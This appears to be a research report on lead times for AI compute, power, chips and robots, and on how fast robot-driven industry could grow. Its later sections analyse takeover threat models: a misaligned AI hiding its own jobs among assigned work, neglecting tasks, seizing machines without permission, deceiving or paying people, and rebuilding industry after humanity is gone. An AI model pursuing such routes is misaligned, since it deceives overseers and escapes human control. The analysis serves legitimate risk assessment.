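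Panels in a sunny place produce about a quarter of their maximum output on average, so the Nevada panels provide roughly 3 megawatts around the clock. Scaling this system up to supply 200 megawatts would take about 800 megawatts of panels and 4,200 megawatt-hours of batteries. At an assumed $1,000 per kilowatt of panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour of storage, this would cost about $1.6 billion, around three times as much as the nine gas turbines, although the panels need no fuel. A site with no grid backup would need even more equipment to get through cloudy weeks.

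Many factories make solar panels and batteries in small units, so building the site would probably take most of the time. One to two years is a reasonable assumption for 200 megawatts. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) projects that the United States will add somewhat more than 20 gigawatts of solar panels a year. Diverting 20 gigawatts of those panels to data centres would meet about 5 gigawatts of constant demand.

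Going completely off the grid also creates a safety problem. A circuit breaker normally detects a short circuit by the surge in current. Engines and turbines can deliver five to ten times their normal current during a short circuit, but the electronics attached to solar panels and batteries allow only about 1.2 to 2 times. An off-grid solar site therefore needs extra spinning machines, called synchronous condensers, or another way to detect short circuits.

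### Sites that already have a connection

A cryptocurrency mine is a building full of computers with its own substation and a contract for electricity. An AI company can lease the site, remove the mining machines, and install accelerators along with better cooling and network links. Amazon, for example, leases the Black Pearl site from Cipher, which started as a bitcoin miner. Such sites range from a few megawatts to hundreds. The electricity costs about the same as other grid power, and the main delay is refitting or replacing the building, which takes perhaps a year.

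Each cryptocurrency mining site can be taken over only once. In Texas, miners had registered more than 750 megawatts of demand that the grid operator could turn down when supplies were short, enough for about four orders of 200 megawatts each. Other mines exist, but not all would suit an AI data centre. One Texas mining company sometimes cut its use by 95% at peak times, and a connection that relies on such cuts would be less useful to a company that wanted to run its chips constantly.

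### Spare capacity on the grid

Small cuts in a new user's demand at peak times can be enough to make room for it on the grid. Utilities build enough power stations to meet demand on the hottest afternoon or coldest morning of the year, and much of that equipment stands idle at other times. A new user that runs constantly adds to the peak and may require new power stations. If it can cut its demand during the peak, it can use the spare capacity for the rest of the year.

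Duke University researchers Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) estimated how much room this would create in *Rethinking Load Growth*. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid regions, which cover about 95% of US peak demand. They took each region's highest past summer and winter demand as the most it could supply in those seasons, then added a new user with constant demand. Whenever total demand exceeded the limit, the new user had to cut back by the difference. For example, if a region's limit were 100 gigawatts and existing users needed 97, a new 5-gigawatt user would have to cut back by 2 gigawatts for that hour.

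The researchers then raised the new demand until the cuts reached a chosen share of the energy the new user would consume in a year at full power:

| Energy given up | New demand the grid could supply | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

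In 88% of the hours with cuts, the new user could keep at least half its power. At the 0.5% level, a 200-megawatt data centre would give up the equivalent of 44 hours at full power each year. During cuts, it could slow its chips, start backup generators or use batteries. A 420-megawatt-hour battery could keep all its computing running through a cut of average length, even if it had to disconnect from the grid completely.

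The study's main weakness is that it assumes power can flow freely within each region. A data centre could overload a local line or transformer even when the region had plenty of electricity. Norris and colleagues warn that their totals are therefore not an accurate estimate of how much demand the grid can add. They also say the totals could be too low, because utilities keep reserves above the highest demand they have recorded.

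In June 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculated that spare capacity was close to zero across the United States and would turn negative by 2027. PJM, the largest grid region in the Duke study, had secured a reserve of only 14.4% for 2027/28, against a target of about 20%. Their calculation is for users who need power at all times, so it does not contradict the Duke results. They say flexible demand could easily make room for tens of gigawatts of new demand, although they expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow this down. Other new users have taken some of the spare capacity since the Duke data ended in 2024. Ontiveros and colleagues expect US data-centre capacity to grow by 21 gigawatts in 2026.

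Some utilities have begun to use the idea. Google has flexible-demand agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and TVA, according to the Nicholas Institute, the Duke centre that published the study. Texas has created a type of connection that lets the grid operator reduce a data centre's power when lines are overloaded. For example, the operator might limit a 150-megawatt site to 100 megawatts until new lines are ready.

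### Have the queues moved?

Demand for smaller generators has grown much faster than deliveries. By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues had counted 75 gigawatts of firm orders for on-site power at AI data centres, including about 20 gigawatts from the second quarter. They expected on-site plants to power only about 3 gigawatts of US data-centre computing equipment by the end of the year.

Turbine order books have filled fastest, partly because utilities want turbines too. The first free production slots are now after 2030. That wait is far longer than the 12 to 36 months quoted for small turbines nine months earlier, but it covers turbines in general, so some small models may be available sooner. New manufacturers have added little supply so far. Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet, plans to make 200 megawatts of turbines in 2027 and a gigawatt in 2028. Its first customer,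 Crusoe, has ordered 1.2 gigawatts, all of the planned output for both years.

Fuel cells also have a backlog. Bloom has about 3.8 gigawatts of data-centre orders and said it could reach a production rate of 2 gigawatts a year by the end of 2026. At that rate, filling the orders would take almost two years. Plans for a single Oracle project in New Mexico call for 2.45 gigawatts.

Engine makers are expanding more quickly. INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, could produce 3.5 gigawatts a year in 2025 and expects to reach about 10 by 2030. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level. By September 2026, 22 manufacturers had each won data-centre orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier.

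Smaller equipment therefore now has a queue too, but the wait for engines and fuel cells still seems shorter than for heavy-duty turbines. Some turbine orders are speculative, and buyers without a site have begun to resell their slots, in one case for 16% above the factory price, or 46% including all costs. Someone who buys a resold slot can get a turbine within a couple of years instead of about five.

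Transformers and switchgear may become the next bottleneck. A new high-voltage grid connection needs a large transformer and circuit breakers, even if the user agrees to flexible demand. Utilities have postponed connections from 2027 to 2029 because this equipment was unavailable. A former mine already has the equipment for a high-voltage connection. Generators close to the data centre can supply power at medium voltage without the largest transformers, but they still need switchgear and many smaller transformers. Holbrook and colleagues think this equipment is increasingly likely to delay on-site plants.

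### From 200 megawatts to 10 gigawatts

The quickest way to get 200 megawatts is to rent or buy existing mobile turbines. Judging by Colossus 1, a buyer who could get nine 30-megawatt machines, switchgear and a gas connection could probably have power in three to four months. A buyer with priority would wait 18 to 22 weeks for the sample order's accelerators, so the power could be ready first. An ordinary buyer who had to order new piston engines would wait 15 to 24 months or more, which is still within the 12 to 28 months that buyer would wait for the accelerators.

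Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an off-grid power plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. The order's racks draw 167 megawatts, so a plant for them would cost about $830 million. Paying 46% extra for the turbines would bring this to almost $1.1 billion. The accelerators would cost $3 billion at the $30,000 each assumed earlier.

An order for 10 gigawatts would be 50 times as large. A bigger fleet needs proportionally fewer spares, so with 15% extra it would take about 11.5 gigawatts of generators. Not enough mobile turbines are available to rent, and the buyer would have to wait for factories. Suppose it had first claim on everything that four manufacturers made in 2027:

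- INNIO: about 6 gigawatts, if it expands steadily towards its 2030 target
- Bloom: 2 gigawatts
- Caterpillar's small turbines: 1.2 gigawatts, their peak output in 2022
- Boom: 0.2 gigawatts

That is about 9.4 gigawatts a year, so production would take around 15 months. Installing the last machines could bring the total to about two years. Buying from other manufacturers as well would shorten this, but a buyer who got only a fifth of the four companies' output would need about six years. Building at xAI's Southaven pace would take about six and a half years.

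| | 200 megawatts | 10 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | 9 turbines of 30 MW | About 2,600 engines of 4.5 MW, or a mixture |
| Cost of the plant | About $0.8 billion | About $42 billion |
| Natural gas per day | 40 million cubic feet | 2 billion cubic feet |
| Transformers of 2.5 MW | 80 | 4,000 |
| Time with priority | 3–4 months | About 2 years |
| Time for an ordinary buyer | 15–24 months or more | About 6 years at 2027 production rates |

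The gas supply could delay the larger project too. A new 36-inch pipeline in Louisiana will carry a billion cubic feet a day, half of what 10 gigawatts would need. It is only 13 miles long, but its developer expects to put it into service 19 months after applying to build it.

Flexible demand would also be limited in scale. The Duke study found room for 10 gigawatts of new demand on the main Texas grid if the new users gave up 0.5% of their energy, so a single 10-gigawatt buyer would use all of it.

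## What an AI could do with equipment that already exists

Lead times apply only to new equipment, so an AI that gained control of chips, robots or power stations already in use would not have to wait for them to be made. This matters a great deal for computing power, because the existing stock is about as large as what the world's chipmakers will produce in the next nine months. Robots that can do general physical work are much scarcer.

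### How much computing power exists

Epoch AI measures a chip's computing power in H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations the chip can perform each second by the number for Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so it counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The total had tripled during the year, so sales in 2025 came to about 13.3 million. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that held for 2026 as a whole, the calculation is:

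- 2026 sales: 13.3 million × 2.5 ≈ 33 million
- total sold by the end of 2026: 20 million + 33 million ≈ 53 million

A round figure of 50 million H100-equivalents is precise enough here. If four-fifths of that is running, as was the case at the end of 2025, about 40 million are in use. Most of the rest is on its way to data centres or waiting for technicians to install it, which can take weeks or months according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

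A second estimate is somewhat higher. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that more than 60 large sites had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents in July, or 27% of the world's deployed total. That implies a world total of about 44 million, while the sales figures give about 33 million for mid-2026. But the 12 million includes sites still under construction, so the true total in July was probably lower than this estimate.

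Sales of computing power double about every nine months. When sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the total stock grows at the same rate. The figures above are close to that, since going from 20 to 53 million in a year means doubling every eight and a half months. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that computing capacity grows 2.6 times a year, which also means doubling in a little under nine months. Growth was faster in 2023, when quarterly sales rose about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrived.

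### Comparing the stock with new production

If a stock S doubles every T months, it will have grown to S × 2^(L/T) after a lead time of L months. Subtracting the original stock gives the new production:

new production = S × (2^(L/T) − 1)

With a lead time of six months and a doubling time of ten months, new production is 0.52 S, about half the existing stock. With the current doubling time of nine months, it is 0.59 S. The table applies the formula to accelerator lead times, taking S as 50 million H100-equivalents.

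| Lead time | New production as a share of today's stock | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (buyer with priority) | 36% | 18 million |
| 6 months | 59% | 29 million |
| 9 months (Huang's figure) | 100% | 50 million |
| 12 months (ordinary buyer, at best) | 152% | 76 million |
| 28 months (ordinary buyer, at worst) | 764% | 380 million |

These figures are for the whole world, so a single buyer would get only part of the new production. The figure in the last row is probably too high, since TSMC's packaging capacity is unlikely to keep growing as fast as it did in 2024 and 2025.

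With a doubling time of nine months, factories take nine months to make as much computing power as already exists. For any shorter lead time, controlling the existing stock gives an AI more computing power than having first claim on everything the factories make. But an AI that held 10% of the world's computing power and could not get more would hold only 5% nine months later.

The sample order of 100,000 new accelerators is tiny compared with the existing stock. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s, or 2.5 H100s per chip, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026). At that rate, the order would equal 250,000 H100s, or 0.5% of the stock. Even if each accelerator were worth ten H100s, the order would be only 2%. The industry currently sells 250,000 H100-equivalents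 about every two days.

### Robots and power stations

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics, 9% more than the year before and more than double the number seven years earlier. At that growth rate, the stock doubles about every eight years, and six months of new production adds about 4% to it.

Actual production is higher than the formula gives, because the formula leaves out replacements. The stock of robots grew by 9%, or about 410,000, but factories installed more than 600,000. The other 190,000 or so, roughly 4% of the stock, replaced old machines. Retirements matter much less for AI chips, because most of the stock is very new.

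By contrast, an AI that took every humanoid robot in the world would gain little more than one that bought all new production for half a year. Adding up output since 2023 gives roughly 80,000 humanoids in existence at the end of 2026, or about 120,000 if the Chinese industry ministry's forecast is right. About half of them were made in the last six months of that year.

The world's power stations can produce roughly 10,000 gigawatts at full output. A year's production of gas turbines, about 67 gigawatts, is less than 1% of that. AI uses only a small share of the existing supply. In January 2026, the world's stock of AI chips was over 15 million H100-equivalents and needed more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At the same power per unit of computing, 50 million H100-equivalents would need about 33 gigawatts.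 So the shortage described in earlier sections is of new plants and connections, and an AI that could redirect electricity from other users would have plenty.

### Who controls the chips

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its report *Who owns the world's compute?* says that Google alone holds around a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and that about three-quarters of Google's share is its own chips.

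The companies that develop the most advanced AI often rent their chips. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a fifth of the total sold. Much of the rest runs advertising systems, search features and the work of other cloud customers.

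The chips are also concentrated in a few places. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The 86 sites listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had an estimated 44% of the world total in September 2026. They average a little over 200,000 H100-equivalents each, nearly as much computing power as the sample order.

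Records of where chips go are imperfect. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a pattern that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* calls consistent with smuggling. At the $30,000 per accelerator assumed earlier, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 accelerators, although some of the money would have paid for other server parts. Apparently, as many chips as the sample order contains can change hands without appearing in one country's statistics.

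### Three ways to get access

An AI could use existing equipment in three ways:

- run on machines its developer already uses for it
- rent or buy machines, directly or through people acting for it
- take control of machines without their owner's permission

An AI does not have to wait for the machines it already runs on, and a leading model runs on many. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is nearly seven times the computing power of the sample order and more than nine times its electricity. OpenAI's computing power had quadrupled in each of the previous two years, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. A developer that trusts its model will keep giving it more hardware, so the model does not have to order any itself.

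However, an AI running on a machine is not necessarily free to use it. The developer decides which jobs run, and most of the capacity goes to customers and to training new models. To get spare capacity, a misaligned AI would have to neglect its assigned jobs, hide its own jobs among them, or do the assigned jobs more efficiently. Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power did almost 1.8 times as much. Some of that gain came with newer chips, so it does not show how much more work better software could get out of existing machines.

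Renting can be almost as quick if a cloud company has free machines. Very large blocks of machines are rarely free, but they do pass from one user to another. Epoch AI's list of record-size data centres shows Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, xAI's first Memphis site. A customer who took over a site like that would skip every step from making the chips to connecting to the grid. If the machines are already in use, the new customer has to outbid someone for them, like a buyer who pays for another customer's turbine.

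Chips in transit are another possible source. At the end of 2025, the difference between chips sold and chips running was about 4 million H100-equivalents, or 16 times the sample order. A buyer of these chips would still need a powered building to put them in.

If an AI took control of machines without permission, the delay would depend on the owners' security rather than on manufacturing lead times. A few large companies own most of the world's AI computing power. They can afford good security teams and have strong reasons to notice when their machines stop serving paying customers, but a security failure at one of the five largest would expose, on average, about 14% of the world's total. The machines would still be in the owner's building, where staff could disconnect them, and they would still need the same repairs.

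### What the stock cannot supply

Someone still has to replace a failed pump in a data centre. The 5 million industrial robots are little help, because most are arms fixed to a factory floor, each with a tool and a program for a single task such as welding car bodies. An AI could rewrite the program remotely, but it could not move the arm to a data centre.

Industrial robots are also mostly in a different country from the chips. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025 and the United States about 38,500, while the chips went overwhelmingly to the United States. Moving a robot arm to a new job requires people or other robots to unbolt it, ship it, and fit it with new tools.

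The 120,000 existing humanoid robots can move around, but many are small consumer models, and Tesla's still cannot handle general tasks. Even if they all worked well, there would be about one for every 30,000 human workers.

People are by far the largest existing source of physical labour, with more than three billion at work. They already know how to run power stations and repair cooling systems, and they don't have to be manufactured. An AI that could pay, persuade or deceive people would therefore have less need for robots while it was willing to depend on human workers. Cotra's idea of a self-sufficient AI excludes human labour, which is one reason self-sufficiency is much harder to reach than a large amount of computing power.

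### How long the chips would last

Suppose that the supply of new chips stopped. The existing ones would gradually fail, and the stock would shrink.

Nobody has much experience with old AI chips, because the world's AI computing power has grown so fast. It doubles every nine months, so half of it is less than nine months old and only about 6% is more than three years old. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold roughly 700,000 A100 GPUs in 2022. Together they have the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, which is less than the sample order.

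Meta published some of the best evidence on failures after training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024. Faulty GPUs and faulty GPU memory interrupted the work about 200 times in 54 days. If each interruption had meant a dead GPU, the failure rate would have been:

- 200 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 1.2% in 54 days
- 1.2% × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 8% a year

Some of those GPUs probably worked again after a restart, which would make the permanent failure rate lower. But older chips may fail more often than new ones.

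Cloud companies usually spread the cost of servers over five or six years in their accounts. That period is a poor guide to when the chips stop working, since owners often replace chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity, whereas an AI that couldn't get new chips would keep using the old ones.

If a constant share f of the working chips fails each year, the share still working after t years is (1 − f)^t. The table starts from the 40 million H100-equivalents now running and uses an annual failure rate of 8%, along with a lower and a much higher rate.

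| Failures per year | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | H100-equivalents after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 96% | 88% | 82% | 33 million |
| 8% | 92% | 78% | 66% | 26 million |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% | 13 million |

If 8% of AI chips stopped working each year, the world would still have more working AI chips after five years without production than it had at the end of 2025.

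The table covers only the chips. The GPUs in a rack share power converters, network switches and cooling, so one fault can stop every GPU in the rack. If this shared equipment had a 20% chance each year of a failure that shuts down its rack, only 33% of the racks would still be running after five years without repairs. In those racks, 34% of the GPUs would also have failed, leaving 22% of the original computing power, or about 9 million H100-equivalents.

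Simple labour would recover much of the loss. Moving good GPUs from dead racks into working ones would raise the total to 33%. Repairing the pumps and power converters, or making new ones, could bring it back to 66%. These parts are far easier to make than GPUs. For the first few years, then, an AI cut off from industry would need electricity and repair work much more urgently than a chip factory.

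### Could an AI rebuild from scavenged parts?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, imagined the following scenario while arguing with a critic in the discussion of his essay *Foom and Doom*. Everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving an AI as intelligent as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI runs on one chip with a solar panel and remotely controls two robots. The robots can build more robots from salvaged parts, and whenever they find another chip and solar panel, the AI can run another copy of itself.

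Byrnes did not see what would break within weeks or months. Solar panels work for about 30 years, and he cited reports that GPUs can last for decades. The AI would also keep the GPUs clean and cooler than their makers require. He accepted that it would take the AI a long time to be able to run a chip industry, but thought it would have that time.

The critic thought that robots and chips depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. The critic saw electricity as the most urgent problem, expecting the grid to collapse within days and the AI to lose all power within two weeks. Unless AIs had automated the economy first, the critic expected them to need at least 300 to 3,000 years to sustain robot production, because they would have little computing power and the most accessible natural resources would be gone.

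Byrnes replied that he had included solar panels so that the AI would not need a grid. Many home systems shut down when the grid fails, but he thought a skilled engineer could get around that with wires and car batteries. The critic, who had missed this assumption, agreed that on Byrnes's terms the AI could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

Much of the disagreement came from different starting points:

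| | Byrnes | The critic |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | About one chip, or less, for each human-level AI | Much more, at least for the first very capable AIs |
| Electricity | Solar panels that work without the grid | Power stations and a grid that need constant human attention |
| Robots | Able to repair each other and build more from salvaged parts | Dependent on parts from a working industry |
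| Time | No deadline, since nobody is left to interfere | Weeks or months before the equipment fails |

Byrnes's power supply is realistic, although one panel would not be enough. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. A typical panel might produce 400 watts in full sun, and about a quarter of that on average in a sunny place. Running the chip continuously would therefore take at least seven panels, plus perhaps 10 kilowatt-hours of batteries for the night, much less than an electric car holds. Cooling and the robots would need more power, but panels on a large house roof could probably supply it all.

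The number of chips is not a problem either. Byrnes guessed that the AI could find hundreds of millions of GPUs in large data centres. Epoch AI's figures suggest tens of millions, which is still far more than a few robots could collect in years. If each chip could run one human-level AI, there would be enough for tens of millions of AIs or more. If each AI needed thousands of chips, as the critic's view allows, it would need whole racks and a much larger power supply, and roof panels would supply little of that power.

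The robots are the weakest part of the thought experiment. Byrnes pointed out that students have built crude remote-controlled robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal. Repairing another robot's worn gears or rewiring a solar power system is harder, and if both robots break down before they have built a third, the AI can no longer do physical work. Starting with thousands of robots or a large store of spare parts would make this much less likely.

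Byrnes also expected that an AI could eventually make chips with much simpler equipment, by drawing patterns directly on wafers with electron beams, which can produce finer detail than EUV machines. He considers electron-beam machines far easier to build, but they are so slow that he imagined millions of them in square kilometres of warehouses. Their speed is a serious obstacle, since even the multi-beam mask-writing machine described earlier needed ten hours for one mask, and an advanced chip has dozens of layers.

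The chips' failure rate determines how much time the AI would have. At 8% a year, half of the chips would still work after about eight years, and at 20%, after about three. TSMC, with experienced staff and a working supply chain, takes three to five years to build a fab and bring it to full production. An AI starting with a few robots would need far longer, so it would have to keep most of its first chips unused as spares or run a shrinking number of copies until it could make new chips.

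## How fast robots that build robots could multiply

An AI with some working robots could have them build more. A robot can't build a copy of itself alone, because its parts come from many factories, which depend on mines and power stations. But if machines could do all the work in those places, each new batch of machines would add capacity for making the next, and output would compound. Some writers on AI call this an industrial explosion.

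When robots build more robots, lead times delay every round of growth rather than only the first, because new machines can't help build others until they are in place. Going from 100,000 robots to 100 million takes about ten doublings, so a delay that adds six months to each doubling adds about five years in total.

### Forethought's two estimates

In a Forethought research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated the doubling time in two ways. Both estimates assume today's physical technology, unlimited AI to direct the machines and no human workers.

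The first method compares the value of factories with what they produce:

doubling time = value of factory capital ÷ value added per year

A factory's value added is the value of its output minus the cost of the materials and services it buys. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so it would take about two years to produce as much capital as it already has. The note gives both figures in billions, which does not affect the ratio but must be a slip, since the US standards agency NIST puts manufacturing's value added that year at $2.3 trillion in 2012 prices.

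Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year estimate. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out labour, which makes up very roughly half the cost. But robot factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

The second method asks how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself:

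- A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year.
- A robot that works day and night does three times as much, and good AI direction doubles that again, so its work is worth $240,000 a year.
- At a cost of $100,000, the robot pays for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar think a doubling time of five months is too short. The price of a robot includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of factories had to double in one year, that year's robots would have to cover ten times the usual share. Builders would also have to finish factories in weeks instead of one to two years. Both problems largely disappear at a doubling time of about two years, so Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then halve it, assuming that human office and engineering work accounts for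 half the cost of a robot and that AI would do this work almost for free. This again gives about a year or less, though they trust this method less than the first.

The agreement between the two methods is weak evidence, because each reaches one year only after large, rough adjustments. Davidson and Hadshar give a more cautious figure of "a few years" in the same appendix. Both methods also assume that the economy reinvests everything it makes. In a reply to a reader, Forethought noted that people now consume about 80% of output, and that doublings would take five times as long if this continued.

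### How build lags slow compounding

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses a simple model of growth with delays in the third part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Suppose each unit of capital produces a units of new capital a year, and each new unit takes L years to build and install. Equipment that starts work today comes from the output of L years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL). The growth rate g is therefore:

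g = a × e^(−gL)

At growth rate g, the economy doubles in 0.69 ÷ g years. Forethought's manufacturing figures give a = 2.6 ÷ 5.4 = 0.48. With no lag, g equals a and doubling takes 1.4 years, less than Forethought's two years because equipment made early in the period helps to make the rest. With a one-year lag, output depends on the economy of a year ago, which was 71% of its present size. This lowers g to 0.48 × 0.71 = 0.34, so doubling takes about two years.

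The table gives doubling times in years, including for capital that is two or ten times as productive.

| Yearly output per unit of capital | No lag | One-year lag | Two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.96 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 4.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

These figures are only an illustration. They ignore wear, which would slow growth, and treat the whole economy as one kind of machine.

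A one-year lag in building and installing equipment adds about seven months to each doubling, or about six years over ten doublings. Long lags also reduce the benefit of more productive machines. Making capital ten times as productive speeds up growth tenfold if there is no lag, but only about threefold if the lag is two years. An AI that had already made its factories very productive would therefore gain most from shortening this lag.

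### People working under AI direction

Physical output could rise before robots were good enough to replace people. Forethought expects a first stage in which AI directs human workers. They might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could advise each of them in real time, while other AI systems improved whole factories and coordinated large projects. Forethought estimates the gains as follows:

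| Source of the gain | Increase in physical output |
|---|---|
| Workers become more productive | About 2 times |
| Organisations run better | About 3 times |
| Office workers move to manual jobs | About 2 times |
| All three together | About 10 times |

It thinks this tenfold increase could happen within a few years.

Forethought's estimate of the gain from better organisation is probably too high. It is based on the gap between average and top firms. In similar data for factories, Binder found that a plant better than 90% of its industry makes about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. He attributes only a third of the variation between plants to things AI could supply, such as good management and research, which implies a gain of a little over 10%. The two estimates are not fully comparable, because Forethought looks at firms further above the average.

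More and better workers can't raise output much where machines are the limit, as in a busy chip fab. Ten times the output would also need far more materials and electricity. The gains should be largest in work such as construction, where extra labour helps more. This stage needs no new robots, but needs millions of people to follow an AI's instructions.

### Binder's model of a whole economy

Davidson and Hadshar's first method treats manufacturing as a single block. Binder (2026) used much more detailed data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. US government input-output tables show what each of 402 industries buys from all the others. Aluminium smelters, for example, buy electricity, ore and machining. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds. The latest detailed set is for 2017.

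Binder keeps the production methods of 2017 but replaces the workers with computers and $30,000 robots. He then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested their entire output. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes the calculation, which comes down to one equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

- x is the list of what each industry produces in a year.
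- Ax is what the industries use up in production, such as steel and electricity.
- Dx is the output that replaces worn-out equipment.
- gBx is the new capital needed to grow at rate g, where B records how much capital each industry needs per dollar of output.

In a hypothetical economy with one industry, each dollar of annual output uses up 50 cents of materials and 5 cents of replacement parts, and requires 60 cents of capital. That leaves 45 cents for growth, so g = 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75 per year and the economy doubles in 11 months. With hundreds of industries, a computer also has to find the mix of products that allows the fastest growth.

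The table gives Binder's results as doubling times in years. Each row adds one more cost or delay to the row above.

| Included in the model | Today's working hours | Day and night, with maintenance stops |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Build lags | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Consumption of roughly half the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

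The cost of computing is very uncertain. Binder assumes that a server with eight GPUs can do the thinking of more than a hundred workers, but the underlying estimate spans four orders of magnitude. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing each worker took ten times as much computing, the doubling time in the second row would rise from 1.2 years to 2.1 years.

The build lags in the table average one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Builders commit materials gradually, so a six-month average lag corresponds to about a year of construction. Binder also tried longer lags of six months for equipment and two years for buildings. With day-and-night operation and no increase in mining costs, the economy still doubled in a year and a half.

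In the third part of the series, Binder gives each industry its own lag, based on how long the work takes, excluding order backlogs. For example, he allows three months for a power transformer, although buyers now wait years. This applies the head-of-queue test to a whole economy. Ignoring backlogs makes sense once every industry is growing at the same rate, because capacity then keeps up with orders, but it is too optimistic for the first few years, when turbine and transformer makers would still have long queues.

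### Starting from today's economy

Binder's one-year doubling time is for an economy that already produces mostly machinery, metals and buildings. Machinery makes up 1.1% of US output today and 17% in his fastest-growing economy, while construction rises from about 5% to almost 20%. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift from today's economy to the fastest-growing one, with consumption held at its present level.

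Machinery and metal production start small and could double within months. Of the industries that matter most for growth, electricity is the slowest to double, because it is already large and power plants need a lot of capital. Doubling it would take 4.3 years with today's working hours, or 2.4 years with factories running day and night. Accounting for realistic build times raises the 2.4 years to about four. The next doubling would take only about two years, because by then the economy would be making much more of the equipment it needs.

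Doubling the world's 10,000 gigawatts of power stations in even four years would mean adding an average of 2,500 gigawatts a year. Gas-turbine factories can make only 67 gigawatts of turbines a year, so other equipment, such as solar panels, would have to provide nearly all of the increase, and the factories that make it would have to expand first.

Robots are a smaller problem in Binder's model. Their number passes 20 million after about four years and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth year if factories run day and night. Humanoid output has recently doubled about every six months, faster than the model's whole economy could. A small industry can grow this quickly because it takes parts, workers and electricity from a much larger economy. Once it needs more than the rest of the economy can spare, its growth depends on how fast its suppliers expand.

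The model assumes that full automation is available from the first day and that an ideal planner directs all investment, which makes the transition look too fast. It also starts from the present economy, which makes the transition look too slow, because companies will probably have built many more robots and data centres before full automation becomes possible.

### A billion robots from car plants

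Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), estimated how many robots existing car factories could make after conversion. His calculation goes by weight:

- 90 million cars a year × 1,500 kilograms = 135 billion kilograms
- 135 billion ÷ 80 kilograms per robot ≈ 1.7 billion robots
- half of that, to allow for losses in conversion ≈ 840 million robots

Todd rounds this to a billion robots a year and thinks factories might reach that rate in under five years. Without the car plants, growing from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled every year. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than past ones.

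Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who expects a robot economy within months of superintelligence, replied under the post with what he called wild guesses. He thought people working with wartime urgency might also reach a billion robots a year in five years. With superintelligent AI in charge, he expected this to take about one year. He guessed that the AI would take about a week to study the records of companies such as Tesla and SpaceX, design the robots and plan the factory conversions. Six months later, plants would be making a million robots a year. He argued that Elon Musk's companies already work several times faster than their rivals, and that a superintelligence should beat Musk by at least as much.

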